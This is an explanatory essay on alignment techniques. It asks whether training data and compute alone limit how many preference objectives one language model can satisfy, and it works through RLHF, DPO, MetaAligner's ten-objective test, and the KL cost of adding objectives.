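# Whether training data and compute limit how many preference objectives one model can satisfy

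## What it means for one model to satisfy several objectives

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and then draws one of them. Its developers usually train it toward several aims at once, such as making its responses helpful, honest, harmless and concise. Each aim is a preference objective, a quality by which people can judge one response better than another. Some researchers have argued that the number of such objectives has no limit in principle; *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refers to "unlimited simultaneous alignment objectives". On that view, only training data and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would limit the number in practice. To judge the claim for a particular model, one has to know how developers train toward an objective and decide what it means to satisfy several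 together.

### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a very large collection of documents. It can then write fluent text but often falls short of what a user wants, so developers add a second stage, alignment, that uses human judgments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason for the delay and a new date. Another tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. A human labeler marks the polite response as better, and a preference dataset contains many pairs labeled this way. HH-RLHF, a public dataset common in this research, has about 160,000 prompts with paired responses.

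The usual way to turn these choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the study of human choice. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

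Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88 percent. Developers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, to produce the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should produce. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another, but not whether either is good enough to satisfy an objective. Anyone who wants responses to meet a standard of honesty has to set that standard by other means, such as a rule, an automatic check or a person's verdict.

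### Training the policy

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. If nothing else constrained the process, the policy could drift toward responses unlike any that the reward model had learned to score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

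average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy agree. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 90 and 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues explain that penalizing this divergence keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, preserves variety in the responses, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

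The best policy for this combined goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A response that the reference policy never produces therefore still has zero probability, however high its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same relation in reverse. It writes the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompt term cancels because the formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. This gives the probability of each labeler's choice as a function of the policy alone, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses.

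A third method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example responses. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) adapted it to several objectives in *Rewards-in-Context*. They scored every response in a dataset with one reward model per objective, added the scores to the prompt, and trained the model to reproduce the response. Poor responses are also useful because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like. After training, a user who wants a harmless and helpful response puts high target scores for both into the prompt.

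### Several rewards at once

With N objectives, each response has a reward vector: a list of N scores, one for each objective. To train on a list, developers need some way to say how much each score counts. They use a preference vector w, whose weights are zero or more and sum to one. Scalarization combines the reward vector into a single score, and the linear kind takes the weighted sum. The training goal becomes

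average of Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

with the sum running over the N objectives. KL divergence is the common choice for the penalty, although *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states the goal for any measure of distance from the reference policy.

Some outcomes are worse than others whatever the weights. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates, so improving one objective from there makes at least one other worse. If every weight is positive and the penalty is ignored, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

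*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives a small example of why training on each objective separately is not enough. It has one situation and three possible actions, A, B and C, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). For the student's email, the two objectives could be brevity and completeness, a pair close to the one that *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses to illustrate competing aims. Action A is then a one-line reply, B is a full-page letter, and C is a four-sentence reply.

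At equal weights, A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.6. Mixing A and B at random still scores 0.5, because a policy that picks A with probability p and B otherwise has average rewards of p and 1 − p, and half of each always adds up to 0.5. C is the best choice whenever the weight on brevity is between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that had learned only the ideal response for each objective on its own would lack the best response for that range.

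The KL penalty also affects how often the best policy picks each reply. Suppose the reference policy treats the three replies as equally likely and β is 0.1. At equal weights, the best policy picks C 58 percent of the time and A and B 21 percent each. If β is 0.01, it picks C almost always. More comparisons would not change the 58 percent figure, because it follows from the penalty and the rewards.

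A weighted sum can miss replies on the Pareto front. Suppose instead that C has rewards (0.4, 0.4). Neither A nor B dominates it, so it is on the front if the policy has to commit to one reply. But C scores 0.4 under every weighting, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5, so linear scalarization never selects C. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes this as a well-known failing: sweeping through the weights can miss solutions where the front curves inward. If random mixtures count, tossing a coin between A and B beats C on average, with rewards of (0.5, 0.5), but the student still receives either a single line or a full page.

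### Three readings of "satisfies N objectives"

The coin toss shows why the phrase is ambiguous. Researchers who report that a model handles several objectives at once may mean joint satisfaction, trade-off coverage or breadth.

**Joint satisfaction** means that a single response meets the required standard on every objective. If the standard is 0.5 for both brevity and completeness, C passes at its original value of (0.6, 0.6). The coin toss between A and B averages 0.5 on each objective, but every response it produces falls below 0.5 on one of them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so the average journey matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Averaging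 scores across responses before or after applying the weights gives the same weighted sum, but averaging them before applying a pass mark can change the result, so training on a weighted sum does not directly train for joint satisfaction.

Test results show this difference. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed 83.57 percent of the individual instructions but followed all the instructions in only 76.89 percent of the prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.76 and 43.07 percent. Both measures come from the same responses. Contradictory requests are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers had filtered out illogical combinations of instructions.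 Checkable instructions are simpler than preference objectives such as honesty, but in both cases an average over individual requirements overstates how often a response meets all of them. In *DIAL* (2026), five openly available models still followed every instruction in only 61.7 to 83.4 percent of IFEval prompts under ordinary prompting.

**Trade-off coverage** means that one model can be steered to a near-best result for any preference vector, which is a weighting of the objectives. Wang's formal definition requires the system to return, for every weighting, a policy whose weighted score is within a small tolerance ε of the best achievable. The policy may be different for each weighting. A language model can do this by reading the weights from its prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model on prompts that open with phrases like "Be 80% harmless,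 20% helpful", so that one set of parameters behaves as a family of policies. Older methods train a separate model for each weighting, or train one for each objective and then blend them.

**Breadth** means that one model can follow a few objectives at a time, chosen from a large set. For each request, the user names only the objectives that matter. Yang and colleagues designed *MetaAligner* to work this way. The prompt includes a text description of each chosen objective, and the user can add, drop or reword descriptions without retraining the model. The set may include unseen objectives, which are ones that were not used in training.

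A model can do well on one reading and badly on another. Suppose the student wants help with the email and the objectives are honesty, politeness and brevity. One model always produces three truthful, courteous sentences, which meets a reasonable standard on all three objectives. When the student adds that brevity now counts for 90 percent, it produces the same three sentences, although a single line would score higher. This model has joint satisfaction but not trade-off coverage. Another model can follow any of two hundred wishes about style, from formality to dry humor, as long as the student names only two or three of them. When the student names eight at once, it follows only half of them. This model has breadth but would fail a test of joint satisfaction with eight objectives.

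A model can also achieve trade-off coverage without joint satisfaction, as the three replies show. Suppose C scores (0.4, 0.4) and the standard is 0.3 on each objective. A policy that always sends whichever of A and B scores higher under the given weights is exactly optimal for every preference vector, but it never meets both standards, even though C would.

A claim about the number of objectives therefore means little unless it specifies whether it refers to breadth or joint satisfaction. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, a measure of breadth, but its prompts initially had only one to three instructions each, a measure of joint satisfaction.

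### The question

N counts something different in each reading, and so does failure.

| Reading | What N counts | When the model fails at N |
|---|---|---|
| Joint satisfaction | The standards that one response must meet | Too few responses meet all N standards |
| Trade-off coverage | The objectives that the preference vector weighs | For some weighting, the model falls more than ε short of the best policy |
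| Breadth | The objectives in the stock, of which each request names a few | For some small selection from the stock, responses fall below the standard |

Suppose someone fixes the standards, the tolerance and an acceptable failure rate in advance. A given amount of data and compute then determines the largest N the model can handle. Compute here includes whatever a larger model would need. For each reading, the question is whether N keeps rising as data and compute grow, or eventually stops rising however much of either is added. If N keeps rising, data and compute are the real limits, and what matters is how much more of them each further objective requires. If N stops rising, the claim that data and compute are the only limits is false for that reading.

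The readings may have different answers because they treat conflict between objectives differently. Trade-off coverage compares the model with the best policy for each weighting, which already includes any compromises the objectives make necessary. Joint satisfaction, however, requires a response that meets all N standards, and if no such response is possible, no amount of training will produce one.

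## The argument that the number of objectives has no limit

Yang and colleagues presented MetaAligner at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Earlier methods trained a model on a fixed set of objectives, and developers had to repeat the training for every new model. MetaAligner is a separate model that edits other models' responses. A user can always add the description of another objective to its prompt, and Yang and colleagues wrote that this pattern "can theoretically lead to unlimited simultaneous alignment objectives". "Theoretically" here means only that the prompt format sets no maximum, since they did not prove a theorem.

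Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe MEAL in *Meta-Aligner*, a more recent paper with almost the same name. MEAL trains a small network to choose how to weight the objectives for each prompt. The researchers used three objectives per task and did not claim that the number is unlimited.

### How MetaAligner works

MetaAligner learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each objective, the dataset records which response is better or whether they tie. The algorithm sorts the objectives into three lists by outcome, and each list that isn't empty produces a training example. For the objectives on which the first response wins, the editing model, or corrector, receives the second response and is trained to produce the first. For those on which the second response wins, the roles are reversed. Ties go into a separate set.

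Each example follows a text template. It starts with an instruction for the corrector to edit an answer to improve it on certain objectives, then lists the descriptions of those objectives in random order, and ends with the prompt and the answer. For instance, the description of humor is "The response should be cheerful and amusing."

Yang and colleagues work through one pair from HH-RLHF. A user has asked about countries to visit in Asia and now wants to know which one the assistant likes. Response 1 picks Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an because it's a cool place to visit. Response 2 picks Thailand and Japan for their strong culture and unique history. Reward models give these scores:

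| Objective | Response 1 | Response 2 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.37 | Response 2 |
| Harmlessness | 2.15 | 2.17 | Response 2 |
| Humor | 0.43 | 0.29 | Response 1 |

The pair produces two training examples. In the first, the corrector receives Response 1 with an instruction to make it more harmless and helpful, and the target is Response 2. In the second, it receives Response 2 with an instruction to make it more humorous, and the target is Response 1. Neither instruction includes all three objectives, because neither response is better on all three.

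The algorithm keeps the direction of each difference but discards its size. Response 2 leads on harmlessness by only 0.02, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means people would choose it about 50.5 percent of the time, yet the example presents it as the more harmless response. The Kolkata answer isn't noticeably funny either. The corrector can therefore learn little about what a description means from a single example, and needs a great many to learn the pattern. It was given about 253,000 examples with a better response as the target and 82,000 ties, all from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had judged the responses on four objectives: instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness.

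The corrector itself starts out as an ordinary language model. Yang and colleagues built three sizes, with 1.1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and trained each by supervised fine-tuning in three stages:

1. **Warming up.** The target is identical to the answer in the prompt, so the corrector learns to copy.
2. **Equal preferences.** The corrector sees one response from a tied pair, with an instruction to make it equal on the tied objectives, and learns to produce the other.
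3. **Contrasting preferences.** The corrector sees the worse response for the listed objectives and learns to produce the better one.

Every stage minimizes the same quantity,

average of −log μ(y | x, y₀, O)

where μ is the corrector, x the prompt, y₀ the answer it has to edit, O the instruction with its list of descriptions, and y the target. When the researchers left out the stage with ties, the 7B corrector's average results fell by about 3.5 percentage points on each of two datasets. Leaving out the warm-up cost less than one point.

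After training, another model writes a draft y₀ with probability π(y₀|x), and the corrector turns it into a final response y with probability μ(y | x, y₀, O). The corrector needs only the text of the draft, so it can also edit responses from models whose parameters are private, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet.

The template lists descriptions of objectives without weights. A user can include honesty or leave it out, but can't specify that it counts for 70 percent. MetaAligner's claim is therefore about how many objectives a model can satisfy at once, and covering trade-offs between them would need a different kind of prompt. The researchers also trained separate correctors for each of their three datasets, so no corrector trained on more than four objectives.

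### The ten-objective test

Yang and colleagues tested whether the correctors could handle unseen objectives. They had LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, answer 2,700 random queries from UltraFeedback, and the correctors then edited the answers. At first the prompt listed only the four trained objectives. The researchers then added six unseen ones, one at a time, until the prompt asked for all ten at once. The unseen objectives were specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, avoiding repetition, and length, which meant being concise.

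For each objective, GPT-4 compared the edited answer with a reference answer from the dataset and chose the better one or declared a tie. The win rate is the share of all comparisons that the edited answer won, so ties lower it.

Adding a description usually improved the corresponding quality. The 7B corrector's win rate rose by 25.17 points on specificity, 17.5 on readability and 14.5 on factuality. With all ten objectives in the prompt, its win rates on the six unseen objectives averaged 14.25 points above those of the unedited answers.

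Larger correctors did better. The 1.1B corrector improved results only a little on most of the six unseen objectives. The average win rate on those six was 48.5 percent for the 7B corrector and 61.25 percent for the 13B corrector. The 13B corrector also did better on the length objective, where the smaller ones did badly. Win rates on the four trained objectives were generally higher than on the unseen ones, and they did not fall much as more objectives were added.

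Fairness was the one clear exception to the pattern of gains. When Yang and colleagues added this objective, which means avoiding one-sided arguments and considering different points of view, the 7B and 13B correctors improved on fairness but got worse on readability and factuality. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the objectives, and an answer that covers several viewpoints could plausibly be harder to read.

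But the test can't show that conflict was the cause. Fairness was the eighth objective in the paper's list, so the corrector may have had trouble either because fairness conflicts with the other objectives or because eight descriptions were too many for it to follow. Testing a different objective in eighth place would have helped separate these explanations. The distinction matters because a larger model might be able to follow a longer list, but it can't remove a real conflict.

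The test used only models from 2023 and early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the win rates are weak evidence of how many descriptions a model can follow today. But the reasoning behind the claim doesn't depend on a particular model and can be examined separately.

### Asking for an objective is not satisfying it

Yang and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

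- A prompt can describe any number of objectives.
- The corrector can improve a response on any objective it reads a description of, including unseen ones.
- Improving the response on a further objective leaves the earlier improvements in place.

The claim that a prompt can describe any number of objectives is nearly true. The 7B and 13B correctors trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. A description takes roughly 20 tokens, so about 200 descriptions would have left no room for the query or the answer. Prompt length is more a practical inconvenience than a limit in principle, because newer models accept much longer prompts and a user could also run the corrector several times with different lists of objectives.

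However, this premise doesn't show that a response can satisfy every objective in the prompt. A prompt has room to ask for an answer that is exactly one sentence long and also has five paragraphs, but no response can do both. The phrase "simultaneous alignment objectives" is ambiguous because it could mean the objectives listed in the prompt or the objectives that the response meets.

The ten-objective test doesn't measure joint satisfaction either, because GPT-4 judged each objective separately. The published averages are consistent with very different rates of joint success. Suppose the 13B corrector won on each of the six unseen objectives 61.25 percent of the time. If the same responses won on every objective, 61.25 percent of all responses would win on all six. If wins on different objectives were independent, only about 5 percent would (0.6125⁶ ≈ 0.05). It could also be that no response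 won on all six, since the average is fewer than four wins per response.

A response can also win without meeting a fixed standard. An edited answer can beat the reference answer on factuality and still contain a false statement, if the reference answer contains worse ones.

### Generalization from descriptions

A serious argument for the premise that a corrector can act on any description draws on instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many tasks, each introduced by a written instruction. The model can then often follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text what the words in them mean.

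The same could be true of objectives. A language model has already been trained on plenty of advice about how to be concise, polite or fair. Training on a few objectives might then only have to teach it the general skill of reading a description and changing the response to fit. If so, the developer could add a hundredth objective by writing a sentence rather than collecting another dataset. Yang and colleagues rely on this kind of generalization. They "expect" the corrector to handle unseen objectives through in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt without further training.

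Their results give the argument some support. The 7B corrector improved answers on qualities that none of its training examples had named, and results on unseen objectives improved with model size, as one would expect if the skill depends on how well the model understands language. The researchers also gave the corrector's instructions to LLaMA2-Chat-70B, which had no corrector training, and had it revise its own answers. On the four UltraFeedback objectives, the revised answers won between 50 and 63 percent of comparisons, while the paper's figures imply that the unedited answers had won between 36 and 39 percent. A capable model could therefore act on these descriptions to some extent without corrector training. The 7B corrector still did much better on instruction following (67 percent against 50) and on truthfulness, but the two were nearly level on honesty, and the 70B model was slightly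 ahead on helpfulness.

More recently, Lee and colleagues trained a single model to follow percentages written in its prompt. After training a model on one pair of objectives, they tested it on another pair, changing only the wording of the prompt. It traced most of a Pareto front for the new pair. Its results covered a range four to five times as wide as those the original model produced from the same prompts without this training. They conclude that the model had learned to follow preferences stated in the prompt.

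This is a stronger test of trade-offs than anything in MetaAligner, but a narrow one. Lee and colleagues worked with at most three objectives. Their two pairs for assistant responses, harmlessness with helpfulness and humor with helpfulness, share helpfulness, so switching from one pair to the other introduces only one new objective.

Some of the six unseen objectives in MetaAligner's test also overlap with trained objectives or with each other. Factuality means making correct statements and inventing none, which is close to the trained objectives of honesty and truthfulness. Avoiding repetition and keeping the answer short both require the corrector to cut redundant text. Success on an objective close to a trained one is weaker evidence than success on a remote one, such as writing for a listener who can't see the page.

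Six is also a small sample. Even if the corrector succeeded on six objectives drawn at random from all those that users might ask for, it could still fail on as many as 39 percent of the others, at 95 percent confidence. This is because a corrector that succeeds on only 61 percent of objectives would pass all six about one time in twenty. Yang and colleagues took their six from earlier research rather than drawing them at random, and the smaller correctors performed poorly on one of them, length.

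Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) formalize this problem mathematically in *Alignment via Generalization*. They treat what people want from a system as a large population of requirements, each with its own way of measuring failure, its own range of situations, and a threshold for acceptable performance. They then ask how often a system trained on some of these requirements will violate one it has not encountered.

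They prove that developers can check this after training by drawing fresh requirements at random, and they calculate how many are enough. Their measure takes the amount by which a system's average loss exceeds the threshold, on a scale from zero to one, and squares it. To estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population than on its training requirements, to within ε and with a probability of error of at most δ, their simplest method uses

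8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples of each

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each, and the same number of draws from the training requirements. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a smaller test could be enough in practice. Even so, a handful of hand-picked objectives is far too few to establish that a model can follow whatever objective it is given.

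Developers can use the method to test whether a finished system generalizes, but not to learn how to make it generalize. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the question of when learning extends to unseen requirements as an open problem. Even a good result would mainly be evidence that a system satisfies a broad range of requirements, because their central measure is the chance of violating one requirement drawn at random, and they judge each requirement on average performance across many situations. A system with a 2 percent chance of violating any given requirement would be expected to violate two out of a hundred.

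### Whether earlier improvements survive

The claim also holds only if each new objective leaves the earlier improvements intact. This can't be true of every possible objective, since a response can't be both one sentence and five paragraphs long. A defender would have to restrict the claim to compatible objectives. Yang and colleagues don't do this, although they acknowledge that objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness can contradict each other. Their discussion of misuse includes a clearer conflict, in which someone writes a description that asks for sexist or racist content. That description could go in the prompt as easily as any other, but a response that met it could not also be harmless.

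Even if the objectives are compatible, a long list could weaken the corrector's performance on each one. Suppose each new description lowered the win rate on every earlier objective by one point. A test that adds six objectives might miss an effect this small, but a win rate of 61 percent would reach zero after 61 additions. Now suppose the first addition lowers the win rate by one point and each later one lowers it by half as much as the one before. The total loss would then never exceed two points, however many objectives the user added. The number of objectives can be unlimited only if the losses shrink quickly enough that their total stays bounded, and six additions are too few to show whether they do.

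MetaAligner's own results on this point are mixed. In a separate experiment with 1,200 UltraFeedback queries, GPT-4 scored answers from 0 to 10 after the 7B corrector edited them for a single objective or for all four trained objectives together. Editing for all four gave good scores on each, and on honesty it did about as well as editing for honesty alone. Answers edited only for instruction following also became more helpful, honest and truthful.

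But the researchers also found that editing for all four objectives worked less well when a more capable model had written the draft. Editing for one objective gave steadier improvements, whether the draft came from Gemma 7B, LLaMA2-Chat-70B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They say this is because a single objective avoids the complicated interactions between several. If they are right, combining four objectives was already enough to make the corrector less effective.

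### What the researchers conceded and what followed

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that "limited resources" kept them to six unseen objectives and ten in total, so performance on more objectives remains unclear. They propose trying larger correctors and many more unseen objectives. In their paper, "unlimited" describes a possibility that the design leaves open rather than a demonstrated result.

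Later work on combining objectives has often used far fewer. Lee and colleagues (2026) and Xu and colleagues (2026) used at most three objectives at a time and focused on improving the trade-offs among them. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) covers 14 objectives, but spreads them over six tasks. It compares against MetaAligner on only one of those tasks, acting as a helpful assistant, and calls its performance there "comparatively weak". That judgment concerns the quality of the edited responses and does not establish how many objectives the corrector can handle. Other researchers have since run tests with more than ten objectives.

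### The weaker claim that only data and compute set the limit

A more cautious version of the argument would accept that every actual model has a maximum number of objectives, but hold that more data and compute would always raise it. This is a natural way to weaken the claim in MetaAligner, but neither Yang and colleagues nor the researchers who followed them assert it. The nearest statement is in *ParetoHqD* (2025), which presents a method that fine-tunes a separate model for each weighting of the objectives. It lists as a limitation that more objectives may require more compute, and notes that research has paid little attention to this case. This is a much weaker claim, because it leaves open whether anything besides compute limits the number of objectives.

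The weaker claim fits some of the evidence better. It is consistent with the failures of the 1.1B corrector, since a developer could address them with a larger model, which would use more GPU hours. Moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the average win rate on unseen objectives by 12.75 points. The weaker claim could also be consistent with a corrector failing on objectives it is given only as descriptions, because the developer could collect training examples for those.

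The weaker claim still depends on the objectives being compatible, and the fairness result suggests that they may conflict in practice as well as in principle. Adding fairness reduced readability and factuality for both the 7B and 13B correctors, so nearly doubling the model's size did not remove the harm. Two sizes are too few to rule out that a much larger corrector would have avoided it, but a defender of the weaker claim would need to show either that it would have, or that fairness and readability never actually conflicted in those answers.

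## Finding the distinct objectives and the ones that conflict

More training can't remove a real conflict between objectives, as may have existed between fairness and readability in MetaAligner's test. Before estimating how much data and compute are needed, a developer therefore needs to check whether any single response could meet all the objectives. Some objectives may also largely duplicate others, so it helps to count how many are distinct.

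### Why adding an objective can't raise the best minimum

Take a fixed set of policies, such as all those that a particular network could represent. Score each policy on N objectives and record its lowest score, which belongs to the objective it serves worst. The highest of these lowest scores is the best that any policy in the set can do for its worst-served objective:

V(N) = max over policies π of min( J₁(π), …, J_N(π) )

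Here Jᵢ(π) is the average reward of policy π on objective i. If a policy scores lower on a newly added objective than on all the others, its lowest score falls; otherwise its lowest score stays the same. Since no policy's lowest score rises, the highest of these lowest scores can't rise either, so V(N+1) is never greater than V(N).

The three replies to the student show that adding an objective can lower the best minimum score or leave it unchanged. Replies A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on brevity and completeness, so a policy limited to one reply does best with C, whose lowest score is 0.6. If the student also wants warmth, the best minimum stays at 0.6 if C scores 0.9 on warmth, but falls to 0.3 if C scores 0.3, because A and B each still have a zero.

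The same reasoning applies to pass marks. Every response that passes N + 1 standards also passes the first N, so adding a standard can't increase the share of responses that pass them all.

The argument depends on a fixed set of policies. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the Pareto front over a given set of feasible options. A larger model or more data can make better policies feasible and so raise V for every N.

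The argument also doesn't predict the result of a particular training run. Training rarely finds the best policy in the set, so adding a new objective can improve performance on an old one by pushing training toward a better policy. The argument doesn't show how fast V falls, either. V could stay level through a hundred added objectives or drop to zero when the next one is added.

### What compatible objectives cost

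Suppose a base model's response passes each of N objectives half the time, independently of the others. The chance of passing all of them is 0.5^N. For ten objectives, that is about 0.1 percent, or one response in 1,024 on average.

A developer could instead train the model to produce only passing responses. The smallest change that achieves this keeps the passing responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the passing responses had total probability p, each becomes 1/p times as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is then ln(1/p), which for these objectives equals N ln 2 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

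| Independent objectives | Share of base responses that pass all | KL divergence | Average samples per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 nats | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 13.9 nats | about 1 million |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 20.8 nats | about 1 billion |

Each new independent objective doubles the number of samples needed when filtering the base model's responses, so filtering alone soon runs out of compute. Training a policy scales far better, because the policy's required divergence from the base model grows by a fixed 0.69 nats per objective. Independent objectives therefore become harder to satisfy together as they accumulate, but never impossible.

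How far a policy moves from the reference model depends on the KL penalty in training. Suppose each pass earns one point. With β at 0.5, the best policy passes each objective 88 percent of the time, so it passes all ten only 28 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it passes all ten more than 99.9 percent of the time. These objectives don't conflict, so the 28 percent rate is due to the penalty.

The difficulty of the objectives also matters more than their number. If the base model meets each objective 90 percent of the time, meeting ten independent objectives at once requires about 1.1 nats, or about three samples per success. A single objective that the model meets 1 percent of the time requires 4.6 nats, as much as 44 of the easy ones.

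Independence lies between perfect correlation and contradiction. If ten objectives are perfectly correlated, the same half of responses passes all of them, so satisfying the whole list takes 0.69 nats and two samples, just as for one objective. If two objectives contradict each other, p is zero, and neither filtering nor training can produce a response that passes both. Objectives that partly conflict can still be satisfied together, but this takes more nats than if they were independent. For example, if half of responses pass each of two objectives but only 5 percent pass both, satisfying both takes 3.0 nats instead of 1.4.

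In all these cases, a new objective adds −ln(q) to the difficulty of satisfying the full list, where q is the share of responses passing the earlier objectives that also pass the new one. If q is 1, the new objective is a duplicate for these responses, and if q is 0, no response passes the full list.

A developer can estimate q by sampling from the base model, but sampling can't prove that the objectives conflict. If none of 1,000 responses passes every objective, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A single passing response, even one a person wrote, proves that the objectives are compatible for that prompt. To prove that they are incompatible, the developer has to argue from their definitions, as with the request for one sentence in five paragraphs.

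### Correlated objectives are partial duplicates

Objectives with different names often produce nearly the same scores. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), three language models graded university work on three criteria: coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, and terminology and clarity. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two scores rise and fall in exact proportion. For Qwen, one of the models, the published statistics imply that the other two scores accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in the coverage and accuracy score.

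The pattern also appears when models judge chatbots. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate responses to 500 difficult queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, though conciseness was less correlated with the others.

These figures may exaggerate the overlap, because a judge that rates a response highly overall may give it high marks on every criterion. Feuer and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the judges failed to tell the criteria apart. A developer can test this by writing responses that are deliberately good on one quality and poor on another, such as a correct answer in an ugly style. If a judge gives such a response similar marks for both qualities, the overlap comes from the judging rather than the objectives.

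Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied it to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same five criteria. Three factors, which the paper calls quality, accuracy and brevity, explained about 65 percent of the overall variance but only 4 percent of the variance in safety. A developer who replaced the five criteria with these factors would lose almost all the information about safety.

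Even strongly correlated objectives can matter separately. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. Two had a correlation of 0.74, and the correlations suggested only two or three underlying factors. Yet all five contributed information to the decision whether to accept the work.

Suppose the scores on two objectives follow bell curves and half the responses pass each. At a correlation of 0.74, 38 percent of responses pass both, compared with 25 percent for independent objectives and 50 percent for exact duplicates. The second objective adds 0.27 nats, about two-fifths of what an independent one would add. At a correlation of 0.93 it adds only 0.13 nats, but 12 percent of the responses that pass the first objective still fail the second, so the developer still has to check both if both standards matter.

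### How many distinct preferences the data contain

Researchers have also tried to count the distinct preferences in people's choices between responses. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used about 550,000 pairs of responses. They represented each response as a long list of numbers taken from inside a language model and subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

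The method returns as many components as there are numbers in the list, which is 2,048 for one model and 4,096 for another. Those totals depend on the models' design and don't measure how many preferences people have. The researchers tested the 100 largest components on qualities such as safety, humor and scientific rigor, and most of those that performed well were among the first 40. When they combined components to fit a new set of preferences, using more than 100 brought no further improvement. But they tested only a handful of qualities, and a wider range might have needed more components.

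Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 choices that people had made between chatbot responses. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which the researchers grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 percent of the data, and these covered more than 89 percent of the original preferences. When 50 people explained the choices by picking from a list, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35 percent of the time.

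Frequency determined which categories stayed, so the 21 may overlap. They include clarity and thoroughness, which are the two most common, and relevance. The 1 percent cutoff could also remove a rare but very important objective, such as refusing to help with a violent crime.

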